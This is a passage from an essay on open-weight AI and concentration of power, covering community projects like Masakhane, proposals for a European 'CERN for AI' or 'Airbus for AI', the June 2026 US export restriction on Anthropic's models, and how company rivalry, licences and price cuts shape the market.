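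Masakhane has since grown to over 3,000 members on Slack (*The African Languages Lab*, 2025) and has trained more than 100 African data scientists (*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, 2026). This is good evidence that a community can do useful research that companies had neglected. It is less certain that companies will keep neglecting it. In May 2026, Masakhane's African Languages Hub, Microsoft, Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation launched LINGUA Africa, a fund that offers each project up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits (iAfrica, *Masakhane African Languages Hub Joins Microsoft, Gates Foundation and Google.org*). By August the fund had chosen 26 projects covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, 2026). The money is philanthropy, so it doesn't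 prove that a market exists, but Microsoft and Google, two of the largest owners of AI chips, now help pay for the community's work and supply computing for it.

Some African researchers also doubt that giving data away helps the people who made it. Communities often do the tiring work of labelling data without fair pay, recognition or a say in the resulting models, according to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026). Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Esethu Framework* that open licences treat all users as if they had similar resources, when foreign companies with more money and computers can gain the most from an African data set. They released recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, under a licence that is free for researchers and African companies but requires companies from elsewhere to pay. The fees must fund more recordings in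 the same language.

This licence trades some openness for some power. It would not count as open source, because the standard definition forbids discrimination between users. It may also bring in little money. Rajab and colleagues assume monthly fees that start at 1 per cent of the data set's original cost and grow by a fifth each quarter. Over a year, those fees would add up to about 16 per cent of that cost, enough to add less than two hours to the 10-hour data set, yet the paper projects that reinvesting them could expand it to 893 hours.

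### Who should control the technology

The argument about power starts from the view that no single group deserves sole control of AI, however good its intentions. Biderman told the Senate forum that a developer cannot know in advance what will be acceptable in every setting, so the people who use a model need enough information to judge for themselves. Some businesses make a similar case. In Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*, Eiso Kant, co-head of the AI company Poolside, compares dependence on three model companies to an electricity grid controlled by a few firms.

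It is easier to agree that unchecked control is dangerous than to show that open research reduces it. Downloaded weights give their users some independence from the developer, although critics reply that criminals gain it too. But the companies with the most chips can still build the next, better model, and they can read everything the open community publishes. Biderman argued that openly published research, much of it from universities and non-profits, supplied the key components of every large language model. If so, the leading companies have been among its main beneficiaries. Phang and colleagues worried about a similar problem on a smaller scale, that richer laboratories would take ideas from EleutherAI's public discussions and carry them out first.

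Open projects also use the companies' models. In argmin's *Open and Shut*, Recht points out that the Allen Institute used Alibaba's Qwen to generate some of Olmo's mathematics training data, and used written-out reasoning from GPT-4 for harder problems. Anyone can study the resulting data set, but building it depended on models whose training data is secret.

Open models put some commercial pressure on closed ones. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer and an advocate of open models, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that they handle about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 per cent of the money. Little of this pressure comes directly from communities, though. Every release on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, from February 2023 to August 2026, came from a company.

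### Why supporters of openness want different policies

In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, distinguished four motives for supporting open models. One is commercial. A company may gain if a product that people use alongside its own becomes cheap, and investors may want to protect their start-ups from expensive suppliers. Another is scientific, and this is Lambert's own motive. The other two are fear of concentrated power and a belief in freedom, which he traces to the free software movement of the 1980s. That movement held that people should control the programs they run, whether or not openness produced better software.

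The motives lead to different demands:

| Motive | What has to be open | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Usually the weights alone | No new limits on releasing weights |
| Science | Weights, training data and code | Public computing power and clear copyright rules |
| Fear of concentrated power | Whatever lets others do without the leading companies | Laws that limit those companies |
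| Freedom | Whatever users need to run, change and share a model | No government preference for open or closed models |

In July 2026, supporters with all these motives agreed that the US government should not restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter to that effect, and nearly 150 companies eventually backed it. Many had something to gain. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia sells chips more widely when many small builders need them, and that Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. Mozilla also signed, despite its differences with many of the other companies.

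Scientists need more than the July letter requested. Biderman asked Congress to fund public supercomputers and the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give American researchers computing power. She also wanted clearer copyright law, because developers who want to publish their training data fear being sued. Recht wants companies to share the cost of computing for models whose entire training data is public. A company can sincerely support the letter without having any interest in what Biderman or Recht proposes.

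People who fear concentrated power and people who value freedom can disagree about how to regulate AI models. Recht writes on argmin that preventing power from concentrating at OpenAI or Anthropic will require changing the law, and that a ban on closed-weight models would be easier to defend than a ban on open ones. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* defends open models on liberty grounds but warns against any government policy that favours one kind of model over another, which would also rule out a ban on closed models.

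Commercial support can also change quickly. In June 2026, Newcomer reported that Meta had pulled back from its open-model strategy. By October, Lambert's lecture included Muse Spark Open, a new downloadable model from Meta. Its licence requires larger businesses to have a separate agreement if they sell access to the model.

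## The case for public and academic-industrial institutions

EleutherAI's volunteers never matched GPT-3, and frontier models have since become far more expensive. Many people who share EleutherAI's worries about concentration have concluded that volunteers cannot build an alternative, so states, universities and companies must pool their money and computers to do it.

In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues made this argument for Europe. They considered growing compute the main cause of AI's progress. The largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. They judged that competing with the leading companies had become too expensive for any single European government or company.

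Europe was already spending public money on supercomputers, but spread it thinly. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had eight machines with a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million chips by the end of that year. Because EuroHPC divided its budget among many sites, no site could buy more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's next superchips, while Google had ordered 400,000. A bigger budget would not have solved this unless Europe also spent it at fewer sites.

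### What "CERN for AI" means

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to do research that none of them could afford alone. According to GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first floated a "CERN for AI" in public at a Geneva summit in 2017. People have since used the name for very different institutions. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. They describe roughly four kinds of institution:

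| Institution | What it would do | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Rival to the commercial laboratories | Build general-purpose models with public money | The leading companies would face another competitor |
| Shared computing centre | Give many research groups time on large machines | More people could do research, but companies would still own the frontier models |
| Safety institute | Test models and study how to make them reliable | Outsiders would know more about the companies' models |
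| Joint frontier project | Bring countries and companies into one effort to build the most capable models | One developer would replace several |

*CERN for AI*, by the European laboratory network CLAIRE, calls for publicly owned AI infrastructure along with cutting-edge research, which CLAIRE has advocated since 2018. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has considered a version for governance, in which countries would work on AI's risks away from political rivalry.

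The joint frontier project differs most from the others. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a single civilian effort that would pool the resources of many countries and companies to develop AI safely and in the global interest. He is not certain that this is the right plan. The Future of Life Institute (2024) outlined a stricter version, in which all frontier training would take place in one facility. A second international body would monitor compute elsewhere, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of chips.

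Such a project would take frontier AI away from private companies, but it would also concentrate development more than any other arrangement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that merging frontier development into one state project could make a seizure of power easier. Shared control by many states is meant to prevent that, but it works only if the rules stop one member from taking over. People who want a counterweight to the companies rather than a replacement usually mean the rival laboratory or the shared computing centre.

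### A detailed plan for a European laboratory

The most detailed plan for a rival laboratory is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in early 2025 as a sequel to the report by Juijn and colleagues. The laboratory would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its founders would design it to be able to match the best models eventually, though it would not have to do so from the start. At least a quarter of its spending on compute and staff would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model, because quick applications might otherwise take up all of it.

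The Centre for Future Generations chose a Joint Undertaking as the legal form after commissioning a comparison of six existing institutions, including CERN and EuroHPC. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create this type of research partnership, which can accept money from the EU, national governments and companies, sell what it develops and set its own salaries. It is also quick to establish. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, began work ten months after it was proposed. CERN took much longer because its members had to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Seifert, in an informal history, counts almost four and a half years from the December 1949 speech that proposed the laboratory to full ratification.

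Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote, pay substantially more and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research with no obvious military use. The founders would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Major decisions, including the admission of new members, could require large majorities of both the full members and the founders. Members could suspend or expel another member that passed on technology without permission.

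National political representatives would sit on the governing board and set strategy, while the laboratory's leaders would run it day to day. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. Companies could advise but would have no control. The Centre defends giving politicians this role by arguing that governments will try to influence the laboratory anyway and should do so openly.

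Programme directors would choose the research, as they do at DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A director would have three months to refine a plan and defend it before experts. If the plan passed, the programme would run for five to seven years. It would give grants to universities and companies across Europe or, if the work was sensitive, use a team inside the laboratory. The Centre expects many failures and would accept a success rate of about one in ten.

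All this would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. If the EU's 27 members split the total equally, each would pay roughly €1.2 billion, close to what Anthropic pays SpaceX for a month of computing. Pooling the money would make it much more useful. The Centre estimates that buying and connecting about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each with two AI chips, costs €400 million. At that price, €25 billion would buy about 310,000 superchips, or very roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

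The budget is therefore large enough to matter, provided the laboratory spends it quickly. If the leading companies triple their compute every year, a public laboratory that reaches OpenAI's 2025 level in 2027 will have about a ninth of OpenAI's compute at that point. The chips also wear out or become obsolete in about four years, so governments would have to pay to replace them. The Centre wants members to commit for long periods, like CERN's members, who commit for at least seven years.

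The laboratory would start by publishing its models openly, which would let small companies build on them. Once a model seemed too dangerous to publish because it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the laboratory would license the weights to approved firms. It would keep the weights of still more capable models and sell access to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. If this European laboratory caught up with the frontier, outsiders might have no more freedom to study its best models than they have to study Claude. Its advantage over a company would be that elected governments, rather than shareholders, would control it.

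### CERN or Airbus

Hoos and Irgens, chair and deputy chair of the European research confederation CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), attribute CERN's success to how its founders set it up. An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and decades of funding. It accepts only public funds, and no company, single country or outside body such as the European Commission controls it. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body. CERN brings its people and equipment together in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

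The Centre for Future Generations' plan gives up several of these features to save time and attract companies. Its laboratory would have no treaty of its own, take private money and have only political delegates on its board. The choice between the two plans depends partly on how long the research takes. Physicists plan an accelerator over decades, so they need stable funding more than a quick start. AI researchers would lose most of the value of stable funding if it arrived four years late. But a body the EU can create in ten months would depend more on the Commission and the next EU budget, and CAIRNE wants to avoid that dependence.

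Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airbus for AI* that public laboratories already produce models that hardly anyone uses, such as Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra. The institutes behind such models often have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but they lack investors who will take risks and staff who know how to turn research into a product. These institutes also worry more than companies do about copyright claims.

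Tan and colleagues model their alternative on the aircraft maker Airbus. In the late 1960s, Europe's aircraft companies were each too small to compete with Boeing, so France and Germany, later joined by the UK and Spain, combined their efforts, with state funding and promises to buy the planes. Each country specialised, with Britain making wings and Spain making tail sections. Tan and colleagues want countries such as Canada, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the UK to create a Public AI Company in the same way. Members would share the cost of pre-training and sell the results through one API. Each country would also have its own organisation, similar to a national airline, to post-train the shared model for local languages and run it in local data centres.

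A national laboratory, a private company such as France's Mistral or a partnership between the two could represent a country. Tan and colleagues would begin with four laboratories. The company would first find customers for good existing open models rather than train a $2 billion frontier model.

| | CERN | Centre for Future Generations' plan | Airbus-style company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty between states | Joint Undertaking under EU law | Company or consortium, to be negotiated |
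| Money | Public only | Mostly public, with some from companies | Public and private investment, then sales |
| Who decides | Scientific and political delegates | Political delegates, with expert advice | Managers, according to what customers need |
| Place | One site | One centre for staff, one to five for compute | An organisation in each country |
| Main product | Scientific knowledge | Research, models and applications | Models and access to them |

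Airbus is a useful precedent because governments helped build a company that broke into an American-dominated market. But the governments that subsidised the first Airbus could wait years for sales to cover the cost, because airlines keep planes for decades. AI models go out of date within months, so a Public AI Company would need another large investment before it had recovered the last one, and its members would have to agree each time.

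Tan and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in 2021 that OpenAI had looked for public funding before turning to investors, but found no interest. He thought a country that worked better would have made OpenAI a public project.

### Programmes that already exist

Nobody has built an institution on the scale of either plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since applied the comparison to a set of research grants and to its AI Gigafactories, large computing centres in several countries for which it hopes to raise €20 billion. Hoos and Irgens accuse it of playing with words, since neither scheme has a treaty, a central laboratory or independence from the Commission. The gigafactories may still be useful, because they would give European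 developers machines that EuroHPC never had. But they are shared computing centres, and would produce a rival to OpenAI's models only if somebody used them to train one.

The programmes that have begun are smaller and narrower. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource gives academics access to compute. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated computing time. Researchers propose projects, and the organisers decide which ones receive compute. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot received. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, but part of its compute comes from the companies whose dominance it is meant to offset.

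The Current AI initiative funds work instead of lending computing hardware. France, several charitable foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with commitments of $400 million. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years for open data sets, tools and other AI in the public interest. Even the larger sum would cover only a small part of a frontier laboratory's costs, though it could support many projects the size of EleutherAI or Masakhane.

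The Swiss consortium behind Apertus has the clearest result because it has trained a model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which provided the machines. They released Apertus in September 2025 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. With only a few partners, all public and in the same country, the consortium avoided most of the bargaining that an international laboratory would face. A month before the release, Tan and colleagues judged that Switzerland's national AI effort protected the country's independence and had some public-sector users, but could not compete with the frontier laboratories.

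Companies also do joint research with non-profits and universities. For example, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia gave the Allen Institute a grant. Newer efforts include Project Tapestry and a partnership between Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Project Tapestry comes from the AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded in 2023.

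### When the US government restricted Claude

Supporters of public AI have long argued that depending on another country's companies is dangerous, and in June 2026 they gained an example. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model. It limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and released Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public.

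On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the letter required the company to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

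The government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method worked only in narrow cases and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process for doing so.

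On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back from general release, and Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the government would approve early customers one by one.

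European researchers agreed that this was a warning. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin concluded that Europe must develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). In July the European Commission acknowledged that frontier AI comes mainly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

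The episode shows that a government can cut off foreign users of a frontier model overnight, without a public explanation. It is weaker evidence of hostility towards Europe, because Americans lost access too. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, cites reporting that the rule on foreigners was the fastest legal way to force a wider pause. The shutdown was also short, and customers could use slightly older models instead.

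A European laboratory would remove only part of the risk. It would still need chips designed by Nvidia and other American companies, and the US government can restrict those too. A country that already has the chips and the weights can keep running its model during a dispute, even if it cannot train the next one. This is a good argument for a reliable public model reasonably close to the frontier. Weights downloaded from a company offer the same protection, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing them. Meta's changes of course on open models support his point.

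### Slow hiring, unused models and quarrels over sites

Public bodies often take too long to buy equipment and hire people. The Centre for Future Generations answers that a Joint Undertaking can avoid the usual rules on pay and purchasing. Its best evidence for a fast start is EuroHPC, but EuroHPC later struggled to hire. EU auditors found that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of specialists and its small administrative staff. The Centre adds that EuroHPC had imposed restrictive hiring conditions on itself and never made clear who was responsible for what.

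Some public bodies move faster. The Centre admires the UK's AI Safety Institute, which cut through government red tape and recruited technical staff, something the EU's AI Office struggled to do. Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D waited four years after its founding for a law that freed it from many bureaucratic rules. A new European laboratory would need similar freedom from the start, and its member governments would have to keep from interfering afterwards.

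Even a public laboratory that builds a good model may have few customers. Tan and colleagues cite July 2025 figures in which ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4 per cent in France, its home country. After the shock of June 2026, Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European firms still put performance and productivity ahead of control over their AI.

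Tan and colleagues propose that governments promise in advance to use the public model in their own services, as European states once backed Airbus. This would guarantee some users, but it could also leave hospitals and tax offices with a worse product than they could buy elsewhere. Low use is a serious failure for an Airbus-style company but a much smaller one for a shared research laboratory, which, like CERN, can do useful science without customers. Few businesses ever used Pythia, for example, yet researchers learned things from it that they could not have learned from any closed model. This difference is one reason for a government to decide early whether it is paying for a company or a laboratory.

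Countries also expect to benefit from what they fund. They may fight over where the laboratory goes, or support programmes that help their own industries. CERN's founders chose among Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss sites. According to Swissinfo, they picked Switzerland for its neutrality and because scientists from many countries could go there. The Centre for Future Generations proposes putting the main staff in one place, building between one and five computing centres and giving grants to research groups across Europe, so that more members benefit. It would also keep politicians out of funding decisions for individual programmes.

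Spreading the work may be necessary to get governments to agree, but it also divides the compute. EuroHPC's divided budget left each site with too few chips for frontier training. Five data centres of €5 billion each would be far larger than anything EuroHPC had in 2024, but each would still have only a fifth of the planned compute. If every member insists on its share, the laboratory could also end up with too few chips at each site, despite its larger budget.

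### Whether a public laboratory should try to catch up

Some people who want governments to do more about AI doubt that they should compete with the leading laboratories. One co-author of the Centre for Future Generations' report no longer favours a public effort to do so. According to The Decoder, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute believes that Europe cannot compete with the United States in developing models like Mythos. He would instead secure access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity that any new developer would need.

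In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Judith Dada supports serious European attempts to build frontier models but thinks they may fail however much governments spend. As insurance, she also wants a coalition of countries that each control part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan makes much of the other chipmaking equipment. Together they could demand guaranteed access to American models. Dada also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 20 per cent within five years, partly by inviting American companies to build data centres there.

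Bargaining would be cheaper than building a frontier laboratory and could work sooner, but it would do little about concentration because the same companies would go on making the models. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected European customers in June 2026, since Anthropic had to obey the US government. Only an agreement with the US government could have protected them, and only if it kept to that agreement during a security scare. Countries would bargain from a stronger position if they had a usable model of their own, even one some way behind the best.

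## The case that company rivalry or public regulation is the better check

A government that wants its own usable model can already download one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that, according to Mozilla, came close to the best closed models of the time on several coding tests. Some people conclude from releases like this that rival companies already keep one another in check and that non-profit research isn't needed for that purpose.

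Other critics doubt non-profit research for the opposite reason. They think the same few companies will still control the chips, software and customers, whoever releases free models. They want governments to tackle concentration directly, through competition law and rules for AI infrastructure.

### Why companies give models away

Most of the popular open-weight models come from China. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter attracts people looking for open models, so this overstates open models' place in the wider market. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models.

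Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of its successors, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot, but programmers there tried the open models and found them good and cheap. Publishing weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out, but other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot had no capacity to serve. Businesses that refuse to send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers could run the model on their own servers.

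Other developers earn their money elsewhere. Alibaba charges businesses to run Qwen on its cloud, and Meta sells advertising. For Meta, openness may also be a way to catch up with competitors. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's when Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in August 2026 arguing against leaving AI to a handful of companies.

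American start-ups see a market among customers who want cheap open models but are nervous about Chinese ones. Arcee, which has about 30 employees, trained such a model on a budget of roughly $20 million, according to Mint. Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build one, and its *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025) warned that a few organisations would otherwise control the money, compute and talent that AI requires.

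Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, worked out mathematically when openness is profitable for a developer. In their analysis, a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness. Another company, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the model for its own users, and a rival developer later offers that company an alternative. Published weights and tools make both the first model and the rival's cheaper to adapt. Meanwhile, the company adapting the first model gains experience that helps only with that model.

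If that experience is worth little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer should open the model fully and charge a high fee. If it is worth somewhat more, the developer does better by holding information back, which makes leaving harder. If it is worth a great deal, the customer will stay regardless, so the developer can charge a low fee and share more. A company may therefore open or close its models as its market changes, even if its views on openness stay the same.

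Many of the practical motives for giving a model away are also those of a company that is behind. An obscure developer gains attention by giving away a model that few people would have paid for, while the maker of the best model can charge for it.

### What free models do to prices

When anyone may host a model, hosting companies compete to sell access to it, and the price falls towards the cost of running it. Developers of closed models must then persuade customers that theirs are worth the extra money.

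Some customers have found cheaper models good enough for some of their work. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs and moved 90 per cent of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to GLM and its own custom models. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, found that DeepSeek's V4 managed inboxes and calendars as well as Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet at a tenth of the cost. Lindy still uses a more advanced Anthropic model for its own programming.

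Anthropic replies that customers should compare the price of a finished task, since a better model may need fewer tokens. That is fair, but using fewer tokens may not offset a much higher price per token. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so even if it needed only a fifth of the tokens, a task would still cost over ten times as much. Fable would be the better buy mainly on tasks that DeepSeek's model failed, or where mistakes were expensive.

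OpenAI and Anthropic then cut their prices several times in two months. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. The last column of the table matters most for programming, because a coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. According to Woolf, this stored text accounts for 96 to 99 per cent of an agent's token use.

| Date in 2026 | Change | New input, per million tokens | Reread input, per million tokens |
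|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model | $1 to $0.20 | $0.10 to $0.02 |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol, its large model, for three months | $5 to $4 | $0.50 to $0.40 |
| 1 September | Anthropic follows Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 | $10, unchanged | $1 to $0.25 |
| 22 September | Anthropic follows Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | $5 to $4 | $0.50 to $0.20 |
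| 22 September | OpenAI follows GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol | $4 to $2 | $0.40 to $0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI follows GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, unchanged | $0.20 to $0.10 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the July cut to efficiency, saying the company had used GPT-5.6 to make the model itself cheaper to run. That explains how OpenAI could afford the cut, but a company without rivals would probably have kept more of the saving. Two weeks earlier, Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026) had linked OpenAI's plans to the gains of Claude and cheap Chinese models. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart.

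Open models seem to have pushed prices down most for the cheapest models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80 per cent and at first left the price of its largest unchanged. The later cuts to larger models look more like competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both released cheaper models on the same day in September. Customers might have gained much of the benefit of those later cuts even without open models.

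Lower prices have not made the leading companies smaller. By October the average price of a token on Vercel, a platform that gives programmers access to many models, had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level, but total spending there had risen. Rivalry has clearly protected customers from high prices, but it has done less to change who can afford to train the next frontier model.

### How a company can stop

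A company can keep publishing weights while limiting what others do with them. Lambert compares the licences of several models:

| Model | Developer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Hosting companies above a $20 million threshold need a separate agreement, and Meta forbids some uses |
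| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Businesses above $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and MiniMax forbids some uses |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Companies above $10 billion must go through a security review |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google | Google may restrict use remotely |

Courts have not tested many of these conditions, and Lambert thinks rules requiring companies to display a model's name have had little effect. Google dropped its special terms when it released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) compared benchmark scores in May and found that models with restrictive licences performed no better than permissively licensed ones, so users could avoid the restrictions without giving up quality. That became harder when Kimi K3 came out two months later.

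Moonshot's condition matters to the price argument because hosts that must pay the developer have less room to undercut it. The threshold counts the revenue of a hosting company and all its affiliates, and Interconnected says almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. When Willison (2026) checked on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did, though prices might have diverged later. DeepSeek's licence has no such condition. DeepSeek raised its own output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August, according to Mozilla, and customers who objected could look for another host.

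The agreements also give governments something to regulate. Interconnected argues that the United States might struggle in court to stop an American company from running weights it had downloaded. The government could much more easily forbid a contract with Moonshot.

A company can also withhold the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. Without that data, users depend on the developer for a successor.

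Finally, a company can withhold the weights of its next model. In spring 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own services, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to a lack of money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. But South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* noted that neither Alibaba nor Z.ai had announced an end to open releases. Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

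Meta changed course twice in four months. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*), and in August it promised to publish the weights of an updated version.

None of these companies can take back a model that people have already downloaded under a permissive licence. But models become outdated within months, so users need a steady supply of new ones. That supply has continued so far because several companies release weights and they have not all stopped at once. The best evidence for relying on company rivalry would be a developer continuing to publish its weights after it had overtaken every closed model and could charge accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that open models still trail closed ones by about four months, so no company has yet been in that position.

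### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia has become the main supporter of open-weight models in the United States. It builds the Nemotron models, leads a coalition of laboratories that contribute to open models, and has invested heavily in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. According to Mint, the American open-weight industry consists of little beyond Nvidia and the start-ups it backs.

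Besides selling more chips, Nvidia gains customers other than the largest cloud companies, some of which design their own chips. These interests make its support more dependable than charity. But the most important challengers to concentration in models then owe part of their funding to the company that dominates chips. Nvidia has no reason to support a developer that would make AI less dependent on Nvidia.

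Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, told the *Wall Street Journal* that other venture capitalists had refused to back the company because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies and xAI took nearly two-thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2026. If investors who own shares in the leaders also decide which challengers get money, rivalry will be weaker than the number of companies suggests.

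This is one reason people who favour company rivalry may still want public money for open research. The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked the US government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared data sets, tools and tests. Companies seldom publish such data sets, tools and tests, because their competitors would use them. Arcee has agreed to build a model for scientific research with the US Department of Energy. Grants and rivalry conflict only if a government pays a laboratory to offer a product that several companies already give away.

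### What openness leaves unchanged

The best-known case against relying on openness is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They accept that open models have advantages, since people can inspect, reuse and build on them, but deny that these advantages do much to spread power.

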